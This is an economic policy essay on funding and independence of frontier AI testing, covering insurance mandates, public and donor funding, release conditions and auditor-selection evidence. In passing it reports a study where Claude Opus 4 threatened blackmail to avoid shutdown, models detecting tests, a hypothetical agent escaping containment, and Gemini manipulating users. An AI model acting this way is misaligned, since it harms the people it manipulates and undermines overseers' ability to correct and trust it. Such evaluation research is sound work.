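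The government could cover losses above the private limit. It already shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers under a 2002 law, which caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. A backstop would help compensate victims, but it wouldn't make the insurer assess more carefully, because taxpayers would bear the extra loss. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. Charging developers a fee based on their risk would reduce this problem, but officials would then have to judge how dangerous each developer's models were, which Weil's plan was meant to avoid.

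Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $5 million of damage, and the court finds that the incident had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. An award of $1 billion would make the developer pay for that risk while still solvent. But if the court put the chance at 0.1%, the award would be $100 million, and there may be no good evidence for choosing between the two probabilities.

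The insurer might not pay the award either. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new standard exclusion for "multiple, exemplary or punitive damages", proposed to take effect in January 2026. If the policy included that exclusion, near-miss damages would make the developer more careful but give the insurer no extra reason to be careful. A mandate could forbid the exclusion, but premiums would rise and fewer insurers might be willing to offer coverage.

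Weil's most practical reply is that many precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Better protection of model weights, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents make ordinary claims less likely, so an insurer has reason to check for them even if it ignores catastrophes. OpenAI's containment failed in the Hugging Face break-in, and the same weakness could contribute to a much worse incident.

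Insurers have less reason to pay for some dangerous-capability evaluations. A $1.9 million laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices build a virus would inform an insurer mainly about disasters far beyond its policy limit, so the insurer would have little financial reason to commission one. Weil would keep public oversight for risks that premiums don't reflect, and would also require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Disclosure and liability would make the assessments insurers already do more reliable, but somebody else would probably have to pay for the virus trial.

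## The case for paying from taxes and donations

Developers, like insurers, have too little reason to pay for research into testing. Once somebody publishes a good way to measure whether a model helps novices build a virus, every developer, regulator and researcher can use it without leaving less for the others. Economists call such a method a public good, and companies produce too few of these because each would rather wait for another to pay.

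Suppose a new biology test costs $3 million to develop. It would save each of six developers $1 million of work on tests of its own, and it would warn the public early enough to prevent $10 million of expected harm. The test is worth building, because

total benefit to everyone = 6 × $1 million + $10 million = $16 million,

which is more than five times the cost. But no developer will spend $3 million to save $1 million.

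The six developers might still build it together, since they would save $6 million between them. But if the test cost $8 million, even a fund run by all six would turn it down, although the test would still be worth twice its price to society.

This argument shows that developers left to themselves will spend too little, but not that taxpayers should make up the difference, because a compulsory levy on developers could also raise the $8 million. Taxes have a clearer advantage when the developer can't be charged. A Chinese company that publishes its model's weights has no reason to pay an American levy, but American officials still want to know what the model can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants a government team to produce "answers the market won't" by testing foreign and freely available models as well as American commercial ones.

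### Building a test and running it

The public-goods argument is strongest for building a test. The cost of running the test on one company's model belongs mostly to that company, because its decision to release the model creates the need for the test. IFP's proposed budget for the American government's testing center allots $24.6 million a year to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field. IFP assigns few staff to tests of general ability, which companies already do well, and concentrates on questions that need government expertise or secret information, such as whether a model helps with chemical weapons or contains a hidden backdoor.

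IFP expects each test to last many years, so staff can move from building tests to running them. That seems optimistic because models overtake experts on many benchmarks within months. If tests become obsolete that quickly, building them is a permanent expense.

Some tests also have to stay secret, because a developer could train its model on the answers. If a developer wrote such a test, it would be reluctant to show it to rivals, who would be reluctant to trust it. A public institute could keep the questions secret and run them on every developer's models.

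Running a test can produce shared knowledge too. The first evidence that any model can break into a well-defended company is useful to every company with a network, which gives taxpayers a reason to fund the most demanding runs. In July 2026, AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer that pays for the computing has a reason to stop the test early. The developer could reasonably pay for a standard run, and the government could pay to find out what a patient attacker could achieve with a much larger budget.

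Dividing the costs this way also answers much of the complaint that taxpayers would be subsidizing some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but it said in September that "long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources" (CNBC, 2026). Government funding would spare Anthropic a bill it can easily afford. The bill would be small for taxpayers too, since AAL-2 audits of all six Accord signatories would cost about $6 million. The polluter-pays principle is a better reason to charge companies than concern about subsidies. Fees can recover the cost of each run and leave taxpayers to fund the shared work, including basic interpretability research.

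### What governments spend

Britain spends far more than the United States. AISI describes itself in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for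 Britain.

Several people want the American center to grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the White House's request for the 2027 fiscal year, and Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* describes a draft bill that goes much further.

| Yearly amount for the American center | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Current allocation, according to AP |
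| $15 million | The allocation plus half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, according to IFP |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a center that runs only basic tests |
| $28 million | The White House's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a center that can do everything the administration has asked of it |
| $100 million | The draft bill, for 2027 to 2029 |

IFP puts the cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That figure looks too high, because federal spending is about four times Britain's, so Britain's $80 million scales up to a little over $300 million.

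The $100 million would be an authorization, which permits spending but doesn't provide money, so Congress would have to appropriate the money separately each year. The House Science Committee advanced a bill on June 25 that would put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Britain also spends public money on the methods that private auditors use. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million fund for research, prototypes and pilot projects in AI assurance, focused on methods that could work for highly capable systems. This fits the public-goods argument because any auditor could reuse a successful method. The fund isn't meant to pay for routine audits of particular companies.

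Countries can wait for each other to pay, just as companies can. British taxpayers fund tests of models that American companies build, and people everywhere benefit from the warnings. The United States has one-eighth as much reason to complain about the cost, and perhaps some reason to let Britain keep paying.

### Political control and secrecy

A tester paid from public money depends on politicians. The White House wants to more than double the American center's budget, but the same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,184 million to $854 million. Those figures exclude projects that members of Congress add for their own districts. A center that relies on NIST for laboratories and support staff could lose some of what it gained.

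The center's recent history suggests that money isn't its only weakness. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has run the center since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

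In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP later reported that the administration had asked staff to answer informally to a White House office. Critics told AP that officials might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would do the public little good if the center published nothing.

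Some secrecy is unavoidable. An evaluator who finds that a model can design a working weapon shouldn't publish the design, and IFP wants the center to draw on classified intelligence. But a classified result isn't much of a public good, because other developers and private auditors can't learn from it. The center could keep the dangerous details secret and still publish which model it tested, how much effort it put into the tests and what it concluded. Congress could make that a legal duty, so that the center would at least have to explain any failure to publish.

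### When public bodies do the auditing

Governments have had to decide in many other industries whether to inspect companies themselves. Stein and colleagues examined nine cases, including aircraft certification, medical software approval, radio device authorization, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the auditing of company accounts. They divide each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

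In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies do more when

- the information is sensitive,
- checking a company's claims is expensive,
- the risks are poorly understood, or
- failure could badly hurt people outside the company.

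Public bodies also do more when a few companies dominate the industry.

Frontier AI meets all of these conditions, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could audit company governance and security and run tests that only query a model from outside. For example, a government might test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, while a private firm checks whether the developer follows its own rules for reporting incidents.

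This pattern doesn't show that public inspection works better, and it concerns who does the work, not who pays. Public employees inspect American reactors, for example, but the owners pay most of the cost.

Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees, while the American center's allocation would pay for 28. The case for public testing could also weaken as the industry grows, since Stein and colleagues expect governments to need private help once there are many audits. A public team that could test every frontier model today would struggle with the 200 or more that analysts expect by 2030.

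### What donors spend

Donors have filled part of the gap, and METR is the best-documented example. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing that CNBC cites. That October, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that a donor initiative had raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organization RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

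Donors pledged much more in 2026. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in the coming year. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, nearly five times the combined total of roughly $15 million. But these commitments aren't yearly income, because donors may spread them over several years and may not repeat them.

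METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At IFP's $350,000 per person, 50 people would cost $17.5 million a year, so $71 million would support METR at its present size for about four years. Its real costs are probably higher, because it recruits people whom developers also want to hire. METR's founder complained about this competition in an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, which called hiring the main limit on METR's work and said fundraising limited hiring. With $71 million promised, finding enough qualified people may now be harder than raising money.

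METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it access to models and large numbers of free tokens. It receives some public money from AISI and from the European Commission's AI Office, which pays it for technical advice. The AI Office's payments are a small part of its income.

### The dispute over METR's donors

When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to host outside evaluators, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave METR as an example. On September 14, the Substack writer Kevin Bass replied in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. Bass (2026) argued that METR could not risk harming Anthropic because METR's funders would suffer if Anthropic failed. He said that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into a foundation, Good Ventures, whose money supports the organizations that fund METR. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's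 payroll".

The public record supports the beginning of this chain better than the end. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz as saying that the Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation". Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's valuation in May 2026, that would be worth up to

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion.

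Nobody can check the amount against Good Ventures' latest available tax filing, which reports $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't list private investments by name.

The connection to METR is weaker. METR's incomplete list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose founding partner is Good Ventures. The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more careful case than Bass. Gyges says that METR has mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient Giving, but that its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up 14% of the total. Losing it would hurt METR, but METR could survive, so "payroll" is a considerable exaggeration.

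A donor with a stake of that size could still have a reason to dislike bad news. If a critical report reduced the value of a $7.7 billion stake by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. No public evidence shows that a donor has tried to influence METR's findings.

Personal ties are harder to dismiss. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that several prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

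METR's published policies address some of these concerns. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Previously, it would accept them from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half its funding. Bass's main complaint was about donors who own shares in a developer, and the current rule doesn't mention them.

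METR could settle part of the argument by publishing how much each donor gives. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, already does this for gifts of $70,000 or more. Its *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving gave the nonprofit $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI may depend on one donor more than METR does, but readers can see this and take it into account.

Gyges also objects to the free tokens, since developers sell tokens for cash and METR's supply could be worth millions of dollars. METR could afford to buy the tokens for its standard evaluations, at no more than $60,000 per model, though its research and engineering use more tokens. But donations can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses, and METR's agreements with developers give it no legal power to insist.

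### Donors' own priorities

Even a donor with no shares in any developer has views about which dangers matter. METR concentrates on whether people could lose control of AI systems, and its donors presumably share that concern. A voter might care more about fraud or the effects of chatbots on children, but voters don't choose METR's research topics. Donors can also stop giving without having to explain why. But they can give money before a legislature has agreed on a budget, and they can support work that the government in power would prefer not to publish.

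The European Union needs new tests of AI models to enforce its own law, but private donors decide whether those tests get built, even though they are public goods in the economist's sense. The EU's AI Office has a legal mandate to enforce the AI Act's safety rules but lacks the capacity, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge therefore recommended $500,000 for the nonprofit FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 for related work at Apart Research. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to endorse violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

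## The case against making release wait for costly tests

If a useful model has to wait for a test result, the public goes without its benefits in the meantime, no matter who pays for the test. Some critics therefore reject release conditions altogether.

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering making developers show that advanced models were "proven safe" before release, as drug companies must. The White House soon softened its position. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, objected that new models take months to develop, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, and that officials could hold up a company's models during an unrelated political dispute. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicted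 that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would significantly harm innovation and competition.

The best-known opponent is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until the spring of 2026 and still advises him on technology. In August, Sacks called a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. He predicted "long queues" of models awaiting approval while China carried on without such delays (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

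### What a test can predict

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks has also dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". AISI complained that many studies of whether models scheme relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Sacks said in 2025 that this criticism showed evaluations used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines".

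One study he criticized gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options, so the result showed that the model could resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

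AISI's criticism concerned tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Dangerous-capability evaluations are more direct and provide good evidence of danger, because a model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can break into networks of that kind. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of safety, because success rates rise with the computing budget. No current test could show that a model was "proven safe".

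Evaluators concede much of this. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities have no agreed evaluation methods. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission technologist quoted by the campaign group Encode, fears that government approval would create "a false sense of security", because a laboratory can't reproduce all the uses of a general-purpose technology.

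But some tests are weak because evaluators have to rush them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A release condition could give evaluators the extra 16 business days, but users would then get the model about three weeks later.

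*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* shares Sacks's doubts but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It accepts that evaluators can't establish that a model is safe, but objects that they let companies proceed until somebody proves a model dangerous. If companies had to prove their models safe, the lack of a good test would be a reason to hold a model back.

### Benefits that nobody counts

A regulator can make a false approval, which lets a harmful product through, or a false rejection, which stops or delays a product whose benefits exceed its harms. The victims know whom to blame if a regulator approves a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital, but if it delays a model that would have helped doctors find a cancer earlier, the patient never learns that the delay mattered.

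Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the term "invisible graveyard" for the uncounted people who die because drug approval is delayed. Its main example is the heart drug propranolol, which reached American patients three years after European ones. The newsletter argues that delaying an AI model could hold back the whole economy, because a model has many more uses than a drug. Ginn's *Washington Should Let America's AI Flourish* adds other losses, such as companies that never start and tools that nobody gets to use.

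An official who is blamed for approving harmful models, but not for delaying safe ones, has a reason to demand one more test, however long it takes. Developers tend to release too early, because they lose sales during a delay but don't bear all the harm a bad model does to others. The official's caution might correct for this, or it might delay releases far too long.

Opponents also expect a release condition to protect the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily meet. This complaint predates the current proposals. In comments summarized in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

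Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier developers and exempt smaller ones. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But a release condition could apply to every new model, whereas restaurants can usually change the menu without waiting for an inspector.

### When a test is worth requiring

All these objections can be weighed in one comparison. A test is worth requiring when the expected harm it averts is greater than its expected cost:

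p × s × H > F + D + (1 − p) × f × L

- p is the chance that the model would cause serious harm if the developer released it without the test.
- s is the chance that the test catches a harmful model and so prevents the harm.
- H is the size of the harm, less any good the same model would have done.
- F is the fee, including the developer's own staff time.
- D is the benefit that users and the developer lose while they wait for the result.
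- f is the chance that the test wrongly stops a safe model.
- L is the further benefit lost when a safe model is wrongly stopped.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 million a day to its users and developer combined. The test costs $1 million and delays release by two weeks, so D is $140 million. There is a 1% chance that the model would cause $50 billion of harm, and the test catches 60% of harmful models. It also wrongly stops 5% of safe ones, each of which then stays off the market for another 100 days, so L is $1 billion. Then

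expected harm averted = 0.01 × 0.6 × $50 billion = $300 million

expected cost = $1 million + $140 million + 0.99 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $190.5 million.

The test is worth requiring, by about $110 million. Fairly small changes reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Expected harm averted | Expected cost | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $191 million | Yes |
| The chance of harm is 0.5% | $150 million | $191 million | No |
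| The test catches 30% of harmful models | $150 million | $191 million | No |
| The test wrongly stops 20% of safe models | $300 million | $339 million | No |
| The delay is eight weeks | $300 million | $611 million | No |
| The test causes no delay | $300 million | $51 million | Yes |

With the other numbers unchanged, the test is no longer worth requiring if the chance of harm falls below about 0.64%, if the test catches fewer than 38% of harmful models, or if it wrongly stops more than 16% of safe ones. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of harm precisely enough to distinguish 0.5% from 1%, so reasonable people could disagree about requiring this test even if they agreed on everything else.

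The fee hardly matters here, because the test would still be worth requiring if the fee rose from $1 million to $5 million. Delay matters more, since each extra day costs $10 million. If the test doesn't delay release, it is worthwhile even when the chance of harm is only 0.17%.

The calculation can also include the false sense of security that Chilson describes. Suppose people take fewer precautions with a model that has passed, so a dangerous model that slips through does 20% more harm. That adds 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.2 × $50 billion = $40 million of expected harm, which isn't enough to change the answer. The harm would have to be about 55% greater to change it.

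Castro's point about foreign competition is a stronger objection to required testing. He expects determined attackers to find similar abilities in models that foreign developers publish. If two-thirds of the harm would happen anyway, the test averts only $100 million of harm and isn't worth requiring. That share depends on how quickly a comparable foreign model appears and whether defenders could use the extra time to fix their systems.

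Blame could distort an official's choice of test. Suppose, with the other numbers unchanged, that a stricter version of the test catches 70% of harmful models but wrongly stops 30% of safe ones. It averts $350 million of expected harm but costs $438 million, leaving society $88 million worse off than with no test. An official blamed only for false approvals would still prefer it to the original version, because it averts $50 million more harm.

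The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would write part of this comparison into law. It defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh that risk, considering the probability and size of both. An IVO would therefore have to consider the benefits that Out of Control argues regulators should count.

This sets a low bar for very useful models. If the model in the example stayed on sale for a year, it would provide $3.65 billion of benefits against $500 million of expected harm, so it would pass without any test, even though the test would be worth $110 million more than it cost. The bill also counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but only its catastrophic risks, which leaves out smaller harms such as ordinary fraud.

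### Alternatives to a release condition

Most opponents of release conditions accept some other check on developers. The least disruptive is a duty to publish, as in the three state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A company can write its report while it finishes the model, so the delay is short and the company bears most of the cost. But this duty wouldn't stop a company from publishing an alarming report and releasing the model the same day.

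Sacks prefers to hold developers liable for their products. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the developers that "it is on them to make their products safe".

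Constantin thinks Europe has made the same choice. From December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the EU's AI Act still requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so Europe is using liability alongside testing.

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have good reason to buy the test in the example without a mandate. But if it could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, the test would save it only 0.01 × 0.6 × $10 billion = $60 million in expected damages. If the developer bore half the cost of the two-week delay, it would lose $70 million by waiting, so it would skip a test that society needs.

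A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users. Out of Control calls it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful tools, which lets them fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Staged release also reduces the cost of waiting. If the first users account for 30% of the model's benefits, delaying access for everyone else by two weeks costs $98 million instead of $140 million.

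Monitoring after release can reveal problems that no laboratory anticipated, and the government could be empowered to intervene when that happens. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Safe models wouldn't have to wait for release, but some harm might occur before an order was issued.

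Neither staged release nor an emergency order works once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy. That strengthens the case for testing such models before publication, although the developers who publish weights may have little revenue to pay for the tests. Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", so he would probably see a test that discouraged publication as having a serious drawback.

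Some opponents of mandatory approval still want the government to test models. Castro would give the federal testing center more money to evaluate frontier models in partnership with developers. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and Dean Ball discuss their proposal for voluntary "kick the tires" testing in Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*. Taxpayers would pay for the center's work, and a developer in a hurry could decline to take part.

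A voluntary system doesn't guarantee a quick release either. In June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5, which led the company to withdraw it for several weeks. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, blames the lack of a systematic process and warns that such decisions look political. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes FDA-style approval but calls the informal version "somehow worse", because companies don't know the standard and have no clear way to appeal. If the release condition were written down and had a deadline, companies would at least know how long they might wait.

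### Harm that nobody can repair

Liability and monitoring both rely on society being able to recover from a mistake. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can if the harm is catastrophic enough. It therefore calls for licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal authority to stop a dangerous activity in advance.

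A large enough harm can justify a slow test. Suppose a model could cause a disaster costing $16 trillion, Weil's figure for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. With the other invented numbers unchanged, an eight-week test would be worth requiring if the chance of that disaster were more than about 1 in 16,000. If the chance were 1 in 160,000, the test would cost roughly ten times as much as the expected harm it averted. No existing evaluation can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the decision would rest on judgment.

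Opponents of making release wait can point out that delay also does irreversible harm when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. But a society can still change its rules after such deaths, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

A better objection is that a huge potential harm can make almost any test look worthwhile. If a $16 trillion disaster had a 1% chance of happening, an eight-week test that caught only 1% of dangerous models would avert $1.6 billion of expected harm at a cost of $611 million. But this calculation compares the test only with doing nothing. Castro wants the country to repair its insecure software, which would also protect it against foreign models that no American test could stop. If spending $611 million on repairs averted more than $1.6 billion of expected harm, the money would be better spent on repairs than on the test.

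## Whether the source of payment changes the auditor's findings

A required test is worth its cost only if the auditor reports what it finds. In the invented example, a test that caught 60% of harmful models stopped being worthwhile once it caught fewer than about 38%. An auditor who ran that test but failed to report four in ten of the harmful models it found would reduce that 60% to 36%, below the threshold. People who want a common fund, an insurer or the government to hire auditors suspect that company-paid auditors hide problems. The most direct evidence on this comes from a field experiment with factories in western India.

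### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. For the factories in the experiment, the rules required an audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The firm had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, a firm had to leave a factory after three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm that filed false reports.

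Factories and auditors admitted that a factory could still buy a report for $200 to $300. Reports cost about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years.

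| | Ordinary audit | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money that the researchers had raised |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings |
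| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories under ordinary audit, without warning the auditors. For soot and other airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and the ordinary audits wrongly passed about 29% of all readings, so the auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the violations.

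The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories randomly assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so the drop wasn't due to the new rules attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under 1.5 times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.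 Honest AI audits would probably also have little effect if nobody acted on them. This is a risk under the White House Accord, because the reports go to the company's own board.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 of benefits. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show what central payment would achieve alone. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work on their own. If factories had still chosen their auditors, for example, the central pool would have paid whichever auditor was most lenient.

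Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, suggest that repeat checks were an important part of the package. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working under the ordinary rules became more accurate after a college had checked one of their clients. A common fund that paid auditors but never checked their work would omit a part of the package that probably made a difference.

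### Changing who chooses but not who pays

An Italian reform came closer to isolating the effect of letting the audited party choose its auditor. Towns there must have an outside auditor review their budgets, and until 2012 the mayor could in practice pick the auditor. The national government, worried about local debts, then replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw. The town still paid the auditor, within national limits that the reform did not change.

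*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched to randomly drawn auditors with towns that hadn't yet, since each town switched when its existing auditor's three-year term ran out. The random draw raised debt repayments by 9% and the budget surplus by 8%. Towns collected over 20% more property tax, mostly by finding properties that had gone untaxed, and didn't cut spending.

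The draw also cut the share of auditors reappointed in the same town from 57% to 1%. Finances improved more in towns where the last auditor chosen before the reform was in a first term and could still be reappointed, which suggests that the hope of repeat business had made auditors lenient. In small towns, however, part of the improvement came from accountants who had never audited a town before, and Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audit reports.

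The results are much less consistent in South Korea, where the regulator assigns auditors to some companies but the companies still have to pay them. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* found that companies with assigned auditors made fewer of the accounting adjustments that managers can use to inflate profits. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, compared the same companies in years with and without an assigned auditor. They found no improvement in any of four measures, including hours worked and how often the auditor qualified its opinion.

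Under Korea's expanded system, a listed company chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator then chooses for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, associate this system with better reporting. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the system's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average and rose only at companies that had previously kept the same auditor for about six years or more.

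One explanation is that a new auditor is more independent but knows less about the company. A company that replaces its auditor after ten years may gain more from the independence than it loses in knowledge, but one that does so after two years may not. OpenAI's relationship with Apollo is still fairly new, so if an assessor chosen by lot replaced Apollo, the loss of knowledge might outweigh the gain in independence.

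The Korean studies also infer audit quality from company accounts, because nobody rechecked the auditors' work. That makes them weaker evidence than the Gujarat study, in which the colleges measured pollution from the same chimneys and drains within a couple of weeks of the auditors' visits.

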